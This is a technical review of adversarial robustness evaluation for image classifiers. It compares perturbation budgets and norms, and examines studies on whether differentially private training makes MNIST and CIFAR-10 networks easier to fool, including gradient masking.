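Yang and colleagues list the typical budgets, with 8/255 rounded to 0.031. They removed a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from the last two datasets. They also proved that if whole classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays so under every perturbation of size up to r. For CIFAR-10, half the distance between classes is about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is larger, but it is also below half the distance between classes for that dataset. So the datasets themselves don't rule out high robust accuracy at the usual budgets.

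Distance between classes doesn't determine how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST that have the same distance between classes. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 91.3% on a smoothed version and 94.6% and 98.6% on two others.

The measurements also cover only images in the datasets. An attacker can make new ones, and a budget may be large enough to turn a 3 into a recognizable 5 that isn't in the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to do this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 images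 by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the image gave it the same new label.

At a budget of 0.3, the algorithm changed the label of 21% of the images, and the hand-made alterations changed 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The usual justification therefore fails for MNIST at 0.3, even though that budget seemed safe based on the distances between classes. A network with 100% robust accuracy at 0.3 would have to keep answering "3" for some images that people read as a 5. At 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues found that a network with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the hand-altered images.

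The problem is smaller for CIFAR-10, though it already appears at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed three people and GPT-4 the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%.

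The three people were all on the research team, so 90% is a rough figure. The images also came from an attack on an exceptionally robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones did. The perturbations that defeat a naturally trained or private network at 8/255 may therefore change fewer true labels. The problem of changed labels can only be smaller at 4/255, where the attacker has strictly fewer options, and it gets worse at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues mention work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used changes of 32/255 to turn images of one class gradually into another.

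### The same number in another norm or resolution

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare because the permitted sets have different shapes. An l-infinity budget allows a cube of perturbations and an l2 budget allows a ball. With d values per image, two conversions help:

- The longest perturbation in the cube changes every value by γ, and its l2 length is γ × √d.
- An l2 budget of γ, spread evenly, changes each value by γ/√d.

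| Image | Values (d) | l2 length of a corner of the 4/255 cube | Change per value when an l2 budget of 0.5 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, gray | 784 | 0.44 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, color | 3,072 | 0.87 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224, color | 150,528 | 6.09 | 0.33/255 |

On MNIST, the l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the whole 4/255 cube, so an ideal l2 attack at 0.5 does at least as much damage as an ideal l-infinity attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, neither set contains the other, because the cube's corners lie outside the ball and the ball includes perturbations far outside the cube, such as a change of 0.5 to a single value.

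Robustness in one norm therefore guarantees little in the other. A CIFAR-10 network that withstands every l2 perturbation of length up to 0.5 must also withstand every l-infinity perturbation of up to 2.3/255, since none of these has an l2 length above 0.5. Withstanding every l-infinity perturbation of up to 4/255 guarantees robustness only up to an l2 length of 0.016, because a longer perturbation could change a single input value by more than 4/255.

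The network also affects which attack does more damage. For a linear classifier with two classes, an l-infinity budget of γ lowers the margin as much as an l2 budget of γ × ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂, where v is the difference between the two classes' weights. The ratio ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂ is 1 if only one entry of v is nonzero and √d if all d entries have the same magnitude. On CIFAR-10, an l-infinity budget of 4/255 is therefore equivalent to an l2 budget between 0.016 and 0.87, depending on v. If the entries of v follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the equivalent l2 budget is about 0.69.

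Image resolution also affects l2 budgets. If the width and height of an image and its perturbation are doubled by copying each pixel into a block of four, the perturbation looks the same and has the same l-infinity size, but its l2 length doubles because the sum of squares has four times as many terms. Going from 32 to 224 pixels on a side multiplies the l2 length by seven, so an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 at the larger size. MadryLab's l2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet, where networks commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, is close to this.

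Bu and Zhang resized the CelebA faces to 224 by 224 pixels and attacked them with an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and an l2 budget of 0.25. Spread evenly over an image, the l2 budget changes each value by 0.16/255. Changing every value by the full 2/255 gives an l2 distance of 3.04, twelve times the l2 budget. Consistent with this gap, one naturally trained network kept 66.89% accuracy under the l2 attack and about 1% under the l-infinity attack. An l2 budget of 0.25 is also much milder here than on CIFAR-10, where it comes to 1.15/255 per value.

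### Budgets that are too small or too large

A budget can be so small that it hardly tests a network. In Bu and Zhang's MNIST experiments, attacks with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 lowered a naturally trained network's accuracy from 99.24% to 97.88%, and a private network's (ε = 4) from 98.32% to 96.32%. The naturally trained network led by 1.56 points under attack, but it already led by 0.92 points on unmodified images, so more than half of the apparent difference in robustness existed before the attack.

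A budget can also be too large to show which of two networks is more robust. In MadryLab's tables, the accuracy of a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network falls from 95.25% to 0.00% at 8/255, and to 0.28% at an l2 budget of 0.5. Two networks could both score zero at 8/255 even if one is far more robust at 1/255.

No single budget works for every dataset and training method. RobustBench's budgets suit the adversarially trained networks on its leaderboards but are too large for many naturally trained networks. The smaller budgets that separate naturally trained networks from one another on color images barely affect an MNIST classifier.

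### Robustness curves that cross

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* so that the analysis of robustness would not depend on the choice of a single threshold. The curves are most useful when those of two networks cross, because each network is then more robust than the other at some budgets.

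Risse and colleagues found several cases where small CIFAR-10 networks swapped places in the robustness ranking as the budget changed. Of four networks trained for robustness, the adversarially trained one was the best at an l-infinity budget of 1/255, with a robust accuracy of 62%. At 4/255 it was third with 32%, and at 8/255 it was last with 8%, while the best network had 27%. All three budgets are in the range papers normally use.

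They also proved that testing at several budgets does not fully solve the problem. For any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers where the first is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. A few tested budgets could therefore, in principle, all favor one network while the other is more robust at the budgets between them. This is a constructed worst case, and real curves tend to be smoother, but it is a reason to plot many budgets when the attack is fast enough.

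Training against a particular budget is one reason robustness curves cross. MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network trained at an l2 budget of 0.5 is slightly more accurate than the one trained at 1.0 when both are tested at 0.5 (70.17% versus 68.63%), but much less accurate when both are tested at 1.0 (40.47% versus 52.72%). Risse and colleagues saw bends in some MNIST and Fashion-MNIST curves close to the training budget, which could mean that training had pushed the decision boundary just beyond the distance tested.

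Two classifiers' curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another. For a two-class linear classifier, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the l2 curve is the l-infinity curve stretched horizontally by a factor of ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂. This ratio usually differs between classifiers, so changing the norm can create or remove a crossing.

The problem persists with newer networks and attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, report that moving away from RobustBench's budget changes the rank of nearly every defense they tested. For l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five places. They propose a ranking without a reference budget. They build an upper curve from the highest robust accuracy that any of the networks achieves at each budget, then score each network by the total gap between that curve and its own.

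This avoids choosing a single budget, but the score still depends on the range of budgets and on the other networks in the pool. It can also hide the fact that two networks' curves cross, since they can have the same total gap when one is better at small budgets and the other at large ones. The curves themselves are more informative for comparing natural and private training.

For example, Bu and Zhang trained four MNIST networks, one naturally and three with DP-SGD, and attacked each with 20 steps of l2 PGD. The table shows accuracy in percent.

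| l2 budget | Natural | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.24 | 98.01 | 98.32 | 98.50 |
| 0.25 | 97.57 | 95.29 | 95.94 | 96.65 |
| 0.5 | 93.32 | 90.28 | 91.71 | 92.97 |
| 1.0 | 66.58 | 63.95 | 73.32 | 77.08 |
| 2.0 | 36.28 | 39.88 | 51.48 | 52.74 |

At a budget of 0.5, the naturally trained network scores 93.32% and the private network with ε = 4 scores 91.71%. At 1.0, the private network is ahead, with 73.32% to the natural network's 66.58%. Linear interpolation puts the crossing near 0.6. The private network with ε = 2 doesn't overtake the natural one until somewhere between 1.0 and 2.0. Privacy would therefore seem to reduce robustness slightly in a paper that tested only at 0.5, but to improve it clearly in one that tested only at 2.0.

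The larger budgets, 1.0 and 2.0, are not obviously too large. Mądry and colleagues thought that MNIST perturbations with an l2 length of 4.5 could confuse even people, and 1.0 is less than a quarter of that. The strength of the attack is a bigger concern. Bu and Zhang repeated the test at 0.5 with APGD and got almost the same scores. But they measured the private networks' lead at 1.0 and 2.0 with 20 steps of ordinary PGD, and a stronger attack might change it.

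The ranking of these networks depends on the norm. Under l-infinity attacks, the private network with ε = 8 overtakes the natural one between 8/255 and 16/255. The private network with ε = 4 stays behind the natural one at every budget tested, by 82.06% to 80.28% at 16/255, although it was well ahead in the l2 test at 1.0.

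## What did the first studies find, and did masked gradients mislead them?

In Bu and Zhang's MNIST tests, private networks did better than the naturally trained one at some budgets and worse at others. Two earlier studies of the same digits mostly found private networks easier to fool. Tursynbek and colleagues reported this in 2020, but their private networks trained with a large clipping norm seemed to hold up well against strong attacks. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues attributed this apparent robustness to gradient masking. Masking in the private networks can't explain the main result, because it makes a network look more robust than it is, and the private network in the main comparison looked less robust.

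### The 2020 comparison on MNIST

Tursynbek and colleagues trained the same small network twice, once naturally and once with DP-SGD. The network resembles LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, and has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Both runs used 50 epochs (passes over the training data), a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 256 images. The private run used a noise multiplier σ of 1.3 and a clipping norm R of 1.

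They attacked both networks with 40 steps of l-infinity PGD, starting from the unmodified image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| l-infinity budget | Natural | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.14 | 96.53 | 2.61 |
| 0.1 | 80.44 | 60.89 | 19.55 |
| 0.2 | 10.15 | 4.36 | 5.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The private network's lower natural accuracy explains little of the difference at 0.1, where the attack made the natural network misclassify about 19% of the images it had classified correctly and the private network about 37%. The difference shrinks at 0.2 and 0.3 because both networks then classify few images correctly.

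Results were similar under FGSM, the single-step attack, where the difference in accuracy grew from 2.6 points on unmodified images to 15.4 points at a budget of 0.12. The private network was also more fragile on MNIST-C, a version of the test set with 31 kinds of ordinary, non-adversarial corruption.

Tursynbek and colleagues put the privacy budget at ε < 5 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Their formula covers a single addition of noise, but their training run added noise about 11,700 times and used a random batch each time. Abadi and colleagues' rough scaling rule suggests an ε of about 2 for the whole run, so the network was probably more private than Tursynbek and colleagues stated.

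### Distances, curvature and CIFAR-10

They also estimated how far each image lies from the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as linear near the image. The estimate is the difference between two logits, divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. Using the l1 norm gives the l-infinity distance, and using the l2 norm gives the l2 distance. On MNIST, the private network's boundaries were closer to the images. This is useful support for the PGD result because the estimate doesn't involve cross-entropy and doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The estimate can still be wrong where the boundary curves.

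Tursynbek and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss by computing the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The private network had higher curvature, which they took as a sign of lower robustness because earlier research had found less curvature in adversarially trained networks than in undefended ones.

The curvature result is weaker evidence than the distances. These networks use ReLU units and max-pooling, so their logits are linear functions of the pixels within a small region. There, the loss curves only because of softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, and this curvature almost disappears when the true class has a probability near 1. A naturally trained network could therefore have a flatter loss because it is more confident.

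The CIFAR-10 part of the study contains no PGD or FGSM results. The natural network reached 81.3% accuracy and the private one, with σ = 1 and R = 3, reached 70.1%. Tursynbek and colleagues considered this difference too large for a comparison under attack to be informative. They reported distances and curvature instead:

| CIFAR-10 measurement | Natural | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Average l-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.268 | 0.238 |
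| Average l2 distance to the boundary | 0.178 | 0.158 |

In both norms, the private network's boundaries are about 11% closer. However, the figures can't be right as labeled. A vector's l1 norm is never smaller than its l2 norm, so the formula can't give an l-infinity distance larger than the l2 distance. Swapping the labels would fix the order, but the l2 distance would then be only 1.5 times the l-infinity distance, and the ratio would be about 44 if the gradient's 3,072 entries were normally distributed. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was higher for the private network, but not all of the top ten were. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is therefore much weaker than the evidence from MNIST.

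### The exception at large clipping norms

Tursynbek and colleagues next varied the noise and the clipping norm R on MNIST, using FGSM as the attack. More noise widened the private network's deficit, and a larger clipping norm also widened it, up to a point. With R = 3, the private network's accuracy fell quickly at first, then leveled off as the attack budget grew. With larger values of R, it leveled off at a higher accuracy. At the largest budgets, private training seemed to improve robustness.

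They suggested that the larger noise might help training escape poor solutions. More broadly, they wrote only that private networks "might be even less secure" and left open whether the trade-off is fundamental. Boenisch and colleagues later described them as concluding that DP-SGD improves privacy and robustness together, which overstates their claim.

To isolate the effect of clipping, they also varied the clipping norm R while keeping the absolute size of the noise fixed. Networks trained with smaller clipping norms were less accurate and less robust. But changing R this way also changes the effective noise multiplier and the privacy guarantee.

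If accuracy plateaus under FGSM as the perturbation budget grows, that is a reason to doubt the attack. Single-step attacks are least reliable at large budgets, and no classifier's true robust accuracy can be much above 10% near a budget of 0.5.

### Three attacks that use different information

Boenisch and colleagues tested whether the apparent robustness was real. They trained two architectures on MNIST, a variant of LeNet and a smaller custom network, both with fewer than a million weights. As in the 2020 study, they trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.05. They chose σ from 0, 1.3, 2 and 3, and R from 1, 3, 5 and 10. With σ = 0, DP-SGD only clips the gradients, so those networks have no privacy guarantee, but they help separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

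The attacks differ in what they need from the network:

- PGD, with l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.5, follows the gradient of the loss.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a short l2 perturbation. It minimizes ‖p‖₂² + c × penalty, where the penalty depends on how far the wrong label's logit is behind the others. If c is too small, the image keeps its correct label, and if c is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary, so the attack finds c by binary search. It needs gradients, but works with logits instead of probabilities.
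- The Boundary Attack uses only the network's final answer. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, however different from the original, and takes a random walk along the decision boundary toward the original. Every point it keeps must still be misclassified. Gradient masking can't affect it because it never computes a gradient.

Boenisch and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified images per network. They report the l2 perturbation that Carlini-Wagner found after 10,000 iterations, and the share of images on which the Boundary Attack succeeded within an l2 distance of 1 or 2 after 25,000 iterations. They don't report natural accuracies for these networks, so the success rates can't be converted to robust accuracy.

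The results for LeNet were:

| Training | Carlini-Wagner perturbation | Boundary success within 1 | Boundary success within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.21 | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Clipping only, R = 1 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 1 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 75.7% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 1 | 1.04 | 36.3% | 76.7% |
| Private, σ = 3, R = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 76.3% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 3 | 1.03 | 41.3% | 81.3% |
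| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 5 | 0.93 | 49.7% | 82.1% |
| Clipping only, R = 10 | 1.12 | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 10 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| Private, σ = 3, R = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The custom network reacted much more strongly to large clipping norms:

| Training | Carlini-Wagner perturbation | Boundary success within 1 | Boundary success within 2 |
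|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Clipping only, R = 1 | 1.41 | 19.5% | 65.2% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 1 | 1.31 | 22.6% | 72.4% |
| Private, σ = 3, R = 1 | 1.24 | 26.0% | 74.1% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 3 | 1.17 | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 5 | 0.80 | 51.3% | 94.2% |
| Clipping only, R = 10 | 1.38 | 17.0% | 71.7% |
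| Private, σ = 1.3, R = 10 | 0.45 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Private, σ = 3, R = 10 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 100.0% |

### How the private networks compare

Within an l2 distance of 1, the Boundary Attack succeeded more often on every private network than on its natural counterpart, for both architectures. The difference was 2.5 percentage points on the custom network with σ = 1.3 and R = 1, and 79 points with σ = 2 and R = 10. With 1,000 images per network, sampling alone gives the smaller difference a standard error of about 1.8 points.

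At distance 2, the private network did better in seven of the 16 comparisons, all of them with a clipping norm R of 1 or 3. The Carlini-Wagner attack also needed a longer perturbation on the custom private networks with R = 1 than on the natural one. So these robustness curves may cross, as they did in Bu and Zhang's l2 tests. Boenisch and colleagues' general statement that private networks are less robust fits the results for large clipping norms better than those for small ones.

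Inferring a crossing from two distances assumes that the Boundary Attack works equally well at both, but the attack sometimes got stuck. On the LeNet network with σ = 3 and R = 10, its success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points between distances 1 and 2 and stopped at 91.8%, even though the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the same network on every image with a typical perturbation of 0.15.

The Carlini-Wagner figures are called "typical" here because they are probably averages. Boenisch and colleagues describe them as the perturbation required for a 100% success rate, which sounds like the largest over all images. But for one network with a listed perturbation of 1.82, several of the altered images were entirely black. Blacking out a digit with just 20 white pixels takes an l2 distance of about 4.5, so 1.82 can't be the maximum.

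The tables also show that the privacy budget doesn't determine robustness. The clipping norm R doesn't affect the privacy guarantee, so the four networks of each architecture with σ = 1.3 are equally private. Yet on the custom network, the Boundary Attack's success within distance 1 rises from 21.6% at R = 1 to 86.9% at R = 10. Raising σ from 1.3 to 3 at R = 1 makes the guarantee much stronger, but success rises only to 26.0%. Since the learning rate never changed, a tenfold increase in R also made the noise in each weight update ten times as large.

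One LeNet result is a reason for caution about small differences. With no noise and R = 10, DP-SGD shortens fewer gradients than with R = 1, so it should be closer to natural training. But the Boundary Attack succeeded on 41.2% of the images within distance 1, compared with 38.0% at R = 1 and 27.5% after natural training. Boenisch and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

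### Seven signs of gradient masking

Gradients can become useless to an attacker in several ways. Boenisch and colleagues distinguish three, following earlier work by Athalye and colleagues:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the network contains operations without a useful derivative or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next, because the network behaves randomly at test time.
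- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for the attack's calculations.

Ordinary DP-SGD leaves no randomness in the finished network, so stochastic gradients are not a likely explanation here.

Researchers usually detect masking indirectly, by checking whether attacks behave as they should. Boenisch and colleagues collected seven such checks from earlier guidelines. To try them out, they picked three private versions of the custom network that appeared to mask their gradients but still had what they call relatively high accuracy. All three used σ = 2, with clipping norms of 5, 6 and 7, and were trained for 50, 40 and 20 epochs respectively.

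| What should happen | Why | Result on the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | They can take the same step and then improve on it | Not tested |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker has strictly more information | Failed |
| Gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free ones | A useful gradient is better than a random guess | Failed |
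| Attacks without a budget always succeed | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class | Passed |
| More iterations raise the success rate | The search has longer to find a perturbation | Failed, success leveled off |
| A larger budget raises the success rate | The larger ball contains the smaller one | Failed, success leveled off |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | A network's own gradients should be a better guide than another's | Failed |

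Violating one of these is a warning, but some violations have harmless explanations. An attack's success rate levels off once it reaches 100%, so only a plateau below that is suspicious. Gradient-free attacks can also do unusually well on MNIST, as Square Attack did in Croce and Hein's tests. Several violations on the same network are harder to explain as harmless.

The unlimited-budget check is still useful on newer networks and attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports tests of a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, used to read ballots. A budget of 255/255 allows any image, so accuracy should fall to zero, but one iterative attack left it at 16%. The cross-entropy version of APGD had the same kind of problem, even though it adjusts its step size automatically.

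### What happened on the masked networks

In the main experiments, PGD eventually reached 100% success at a budget of 0.3 on most networks. On the custom networks with R = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, it stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached 100%. These networks were among the most fragile under the Boundary Attack, which had success rates of 98.3% and 93.6% within distance 1, although PGD alone made them look unusually robust.

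The three networks picked to show masking gave a similar contradiction:

| Custom network | Carlini-Wagner perturbation | Boundary success within 1 | Boundary success within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.20 | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 5, 50 epochs | 1.34 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 6, 40 epochs | 1.64 | 80.7% | 95.2% |
| Private, σ = 2, R = 7, 20 epochs | 1.82 | 82.7% | 99.8% |

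An attack that used only the predicted label fooled the R = 5 network on 95.3% of images within a distance of 1, compared with 19.1% for the naturally trained baseline. PGD's success on the same R = 5 network had leveled off when Boenisch and colleagues increased either its number of steps or its budget.

This comparison mixes norms, since PGD had an l-infinity limit and the Boundary Attack an l2 limit. PGD could usually make much larger perturbations, because an l-infinity limit of 0.3 permits l2 lengths of up to 8.4 on MNIST, although a perturbation with an l2 length of 1 could change a single pixel by more than PGD allows. A gradient-free l-infinity attack such as Square Attack would have been a better test because it uses the same norm as PGD.

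Carlini-Wagner seems to have worked poorly too. It succeeded on every image after 20,000 iterations, but with longer perturbations than on the natural network, so by this measure all three private networks look more robust than the baseline. However, the Boundary Attack found perturbations no longer than 1 for at least 80% of the images on each of them. If the Carlini-Wagner figures are averages, the attack clearly missed shorter perturbations. The entirely black images also suggest this, because the attack sometimes erased the digit when a small change might have been enough. A 100% success rate without a budget therefore doesn't show that the attack works well. Its apparent weakness here also makes the longer Carlini-Wagner perturbations for the other custom private networks weaker evidence of robustness.

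### Zero gradients and very large ones

Boenisch and colleagues then looked at the gradients. At the first fully connected layer, the values ranged from about −10 to 10 in the natural networks and from about −200 to 200 in the private custom networks, where they grew with the clipping norm. The private networks also had a larger share of gradients that were exactly zero. LeNet showed the same tendencies more mildly, without large differences between privacy settings, and PGD never stalled on it. In the three masked networks, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large.

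This pattern resembles the cross-entropy failure that Croce and Hein demonstrated by rescaling a network's logits, since very large weights and activations can produce very large logits. Boenisch and colleagues mention numerical instability as a possible cause, along with earlier research in which private training with ReLU units made activations explode. They didn't repeat PGD with smaller logits or a margin loss, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also measured gradients inside the network, but PGD uses the gradient at the input pixels, so the share of zero gradients they measured is only indirect evidence about the gradients PGD used.

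They suggest that the large gradients may also explain why private networks are easier to fool, citing work in which attacks had a greater effect when gradients were larger. Large gradients alone are not enough evidence for this, because rescaling the logits changes the size of their gradients without moving any decision boundary. The relevant quantity is the margin divided by the gradient's norm, which Tursynbek and colleagues estimated in their distance measurements.

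### Adversarial examples carried from one network to another

A transfer attack creates adversarial examples using the gradients of a substitute network, so it doesn't need the target network's gradients. If these examples fool the target more often than a direct white-box attack does, the direct attack is probably failing.

Boenisch and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transferred between natural and private versions of both architectures, using Carlini-Wagner and PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Examples made on natural networks fooled private ones more often than the reverse. Networks with large clipping norms were especially easy to fool with examples made on other networks, and those on which PGD had stalled appeared to be the most vulnerable. This supports the view that their resistance to PGD came from poor gradients. Examples made on private networks with R = 1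 or 3 also worked better against other private networks than examples made on the natural network did.

The Carlini-Wagner transfer results are hard to interpret because the attack stops at a different distance on each network. It finds shorter perturbations on less robust networks, and these are less likely to fool more robust ones. The PGD tests used the same perturbation budget for every example and showed the same direction of transfer. In the altered digits, perturbations made on the natural network formed connected regions, while those made on more private networks looked more like random noise.

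### Did masking mislead the 2020 study?

Masked gradients probably explain the apparent benefit of large clipping norms. Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the plateau on their custom network and found that attacks that relied less on gradients, or not at all, removed the apparent robustness. This explanation is a strong inference from similar networks, because they didn't test the original 2020 networks and their plateau appeared under PGD rather than FGSM, the attack that produced the 2020 plateau.

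In the main comparison, however, masking in the private network would have raised its score of 60.89%, so a better attack could only lower that number. Masking could have overturned the result only by inflating the natural network's score of 80.44%, and there is little sign that it did. In the 2021 study, natural networks had fewer zero gradients than private ones, and PGD succeeded on all the images when given enough steps.

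Boenisch and colleagues also tested the 2020 setting, σ = 1.3 and R = 1, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. On LeNet, the Boundary Attack succeeded within distance 1 on 38.5% of the private network's images and 27.5% of the natural network's. This agrees with the 2020 result and doesn't rely on gradients, although it was measured in the l2 norm. On the custom network, the difference was small, and under PGD the private network was about as robust as the natural one or more so. The 2020 finding therefore holds for LeNet-like networks and fairly small perturbations, but doesn't extend reliably even to another small network trained on the same digits.

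### How far the evidence reaches

Both studies mainly used MNIST and small networks trained from scratch. Neither tested PGD on private classifiers of color photographs. Both used a learning rate of 0.05 in all their MNIST experiments, which is a serious limitation because private training may need a different learning rate from natural training. The networks that show masking most clearly were chosen to demonstrate it, so they prove that DP-SGD can mask gradients but don't show how often it does.

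The first studies also used large perturbation budgets. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than six times the 4/255 that later studies of private networks often used. Budgets this large are reasonable for MNIST, but they make the early results a poor guide to robustness at 4/255 on other datasets.

### What later papers made of the results

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defenses against one risk affect other risks, and concludes that private networks are easier to fool. It mentions closer decision boundaries, a less smooth loss and gradient masking, and cites Bu and Zhang as an exception that depends on training settings. It calls for more research on when privacy and robustness go together. The summary is fair, except that it credits Tursynbek and colleagues with discovering masking. They had reported the plateau but had not recognized masking as its cause.

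Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, makes a more serious mistake. The position paper cites Boenisch and colleagues as showing that private training raised the success rate of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95%. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, and differential privacy is designed to make it harder. The figures are actually the Boundary Attack's success rates within distance 1, which were 19.1% for the natural custom network and 95.3% for the masked network with R = 5. This misreading would suggest that DP-SGD had badly damaged the privacy it is supposed to protect. The 95.3% figure also comes from a network selected to show masking. With σ = 1.3 and R = 1, the attack's success rate against the same architecture was 21.6%.

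Other researchers have studied whether a network can have both protections at once, which is a separate question from how DP-SGD alone affects robustness. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reviews attempts to combine adversarial training with differential privacy and finds both conflicts and successful combinations.

Nobody appears to have repeated either early study in 2025 or 2026 with AutoAttack or a comparable modern attack. Xu and Chen cite the 2020 study as evidence that private training reduces robustness, but in their own experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they use PGD and report no naturally trained network for comparison. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compares naturally trained face-recognition networks with networks protected by a range of privacy defenses. For three of these defenses,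 the networks that leaked less about their training images were also easier to fool, and a linear fit on robust accuracy explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. But all of those defenses are meant to stop attackers from reconstructing faces, and none of them is DP-SGD.

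## When do private networks score higher than naturally trained ones?

The early studies attacked private networks mainly on MNIST and kept the learning rate at 0.05. Bu and Zhang (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) varied the learning rate and the clipping norm together, and also attacked private classifiers of color photographs. They found that a private network with well-chosen settings can be more robust than a naturally trained one, and suggest that poor settings may explain the earlier results.

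### A linear layer on pretrained features

The main experiment uses head-only training on CIFAR-10, in which only a final linear layer is trained on the private images, using features from a frozen network. The setup comes from *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, where Tramèr and Boneh (2020) were trying to make private classifiers more accurate. A small network they trained privately from end to end on CIFAR-10 reached only about 59% accuracy at ε = 3.

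Private training worked much better with SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. SimCLRv2 turns each CIFAR-10 image into 4,096 numbers, and DP-SGD then trains a layer of about 41,000 weights that maps those numbers to the ten classes. This layer reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with about 95% for the same kind of layer trained without privacy. The privacy guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 training images but not the ImageNet photographs, which count as public.

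The main benefit for a study of robustness is that the two kinds of network start out almost equally accurate. Tursynbek and colleagues had not attacked their CIFAR-10 networks, because the two kinds differed by 11 points in natural accuracy.

Bu and Zhang trained private layers with ε = 2, 4 and 8, and a natural one for comparison. They ran a grid search over learning rates, and also over clipping norms for the private layers. They kept the settings with the highest robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, then attacked the chosen networks at larger budgets. None of these networks was adversarially trained.

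### The main result

The table shows accuracy in percent for the settings chosen for robustness.

| Test | Natural | Private, ε = 2 | Private, ε = 4 | Private, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 94.29 | 89.86 | 90.91 | 91.22 |
| l-infinity 4/255, FGSM | 56.24 | 69.73 | 71.13 | 71.88 |
| l-infinity 4/255, PGD | 53.56 | 68.85 | 70.21 | 71.08 |
| l-infinity 4/255, APGD | 53.56 | 68.85 | 70.21 | 71.06 |
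| l2 0.5, PGD | 63.32 | 72.10 | 72.79 | 73.08 |
| l2 0.5, APGD | 62.93 | 71.97 | 72.63 | 72.99 |

Under attack at 4/255, the private network with ε = 2 is 15.3 points more accurate than the natural one, although it is 4.4 points less accurate on unmodified images. The attack also succeeds less often against the private network, flipping 23% of the images that network originally classified correctly, compared with 43% for the natural network. Under l2 attacks at 0.5, the private network is about 9 points more accurate.

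Which network scores higher depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, the private network with ε = 2 scores slightly higher than the natural one (81.05% against 79.79%). By linear interpolation, the two robustness curves cross near 1.6/255. At 16/255, both networks score close to zero.

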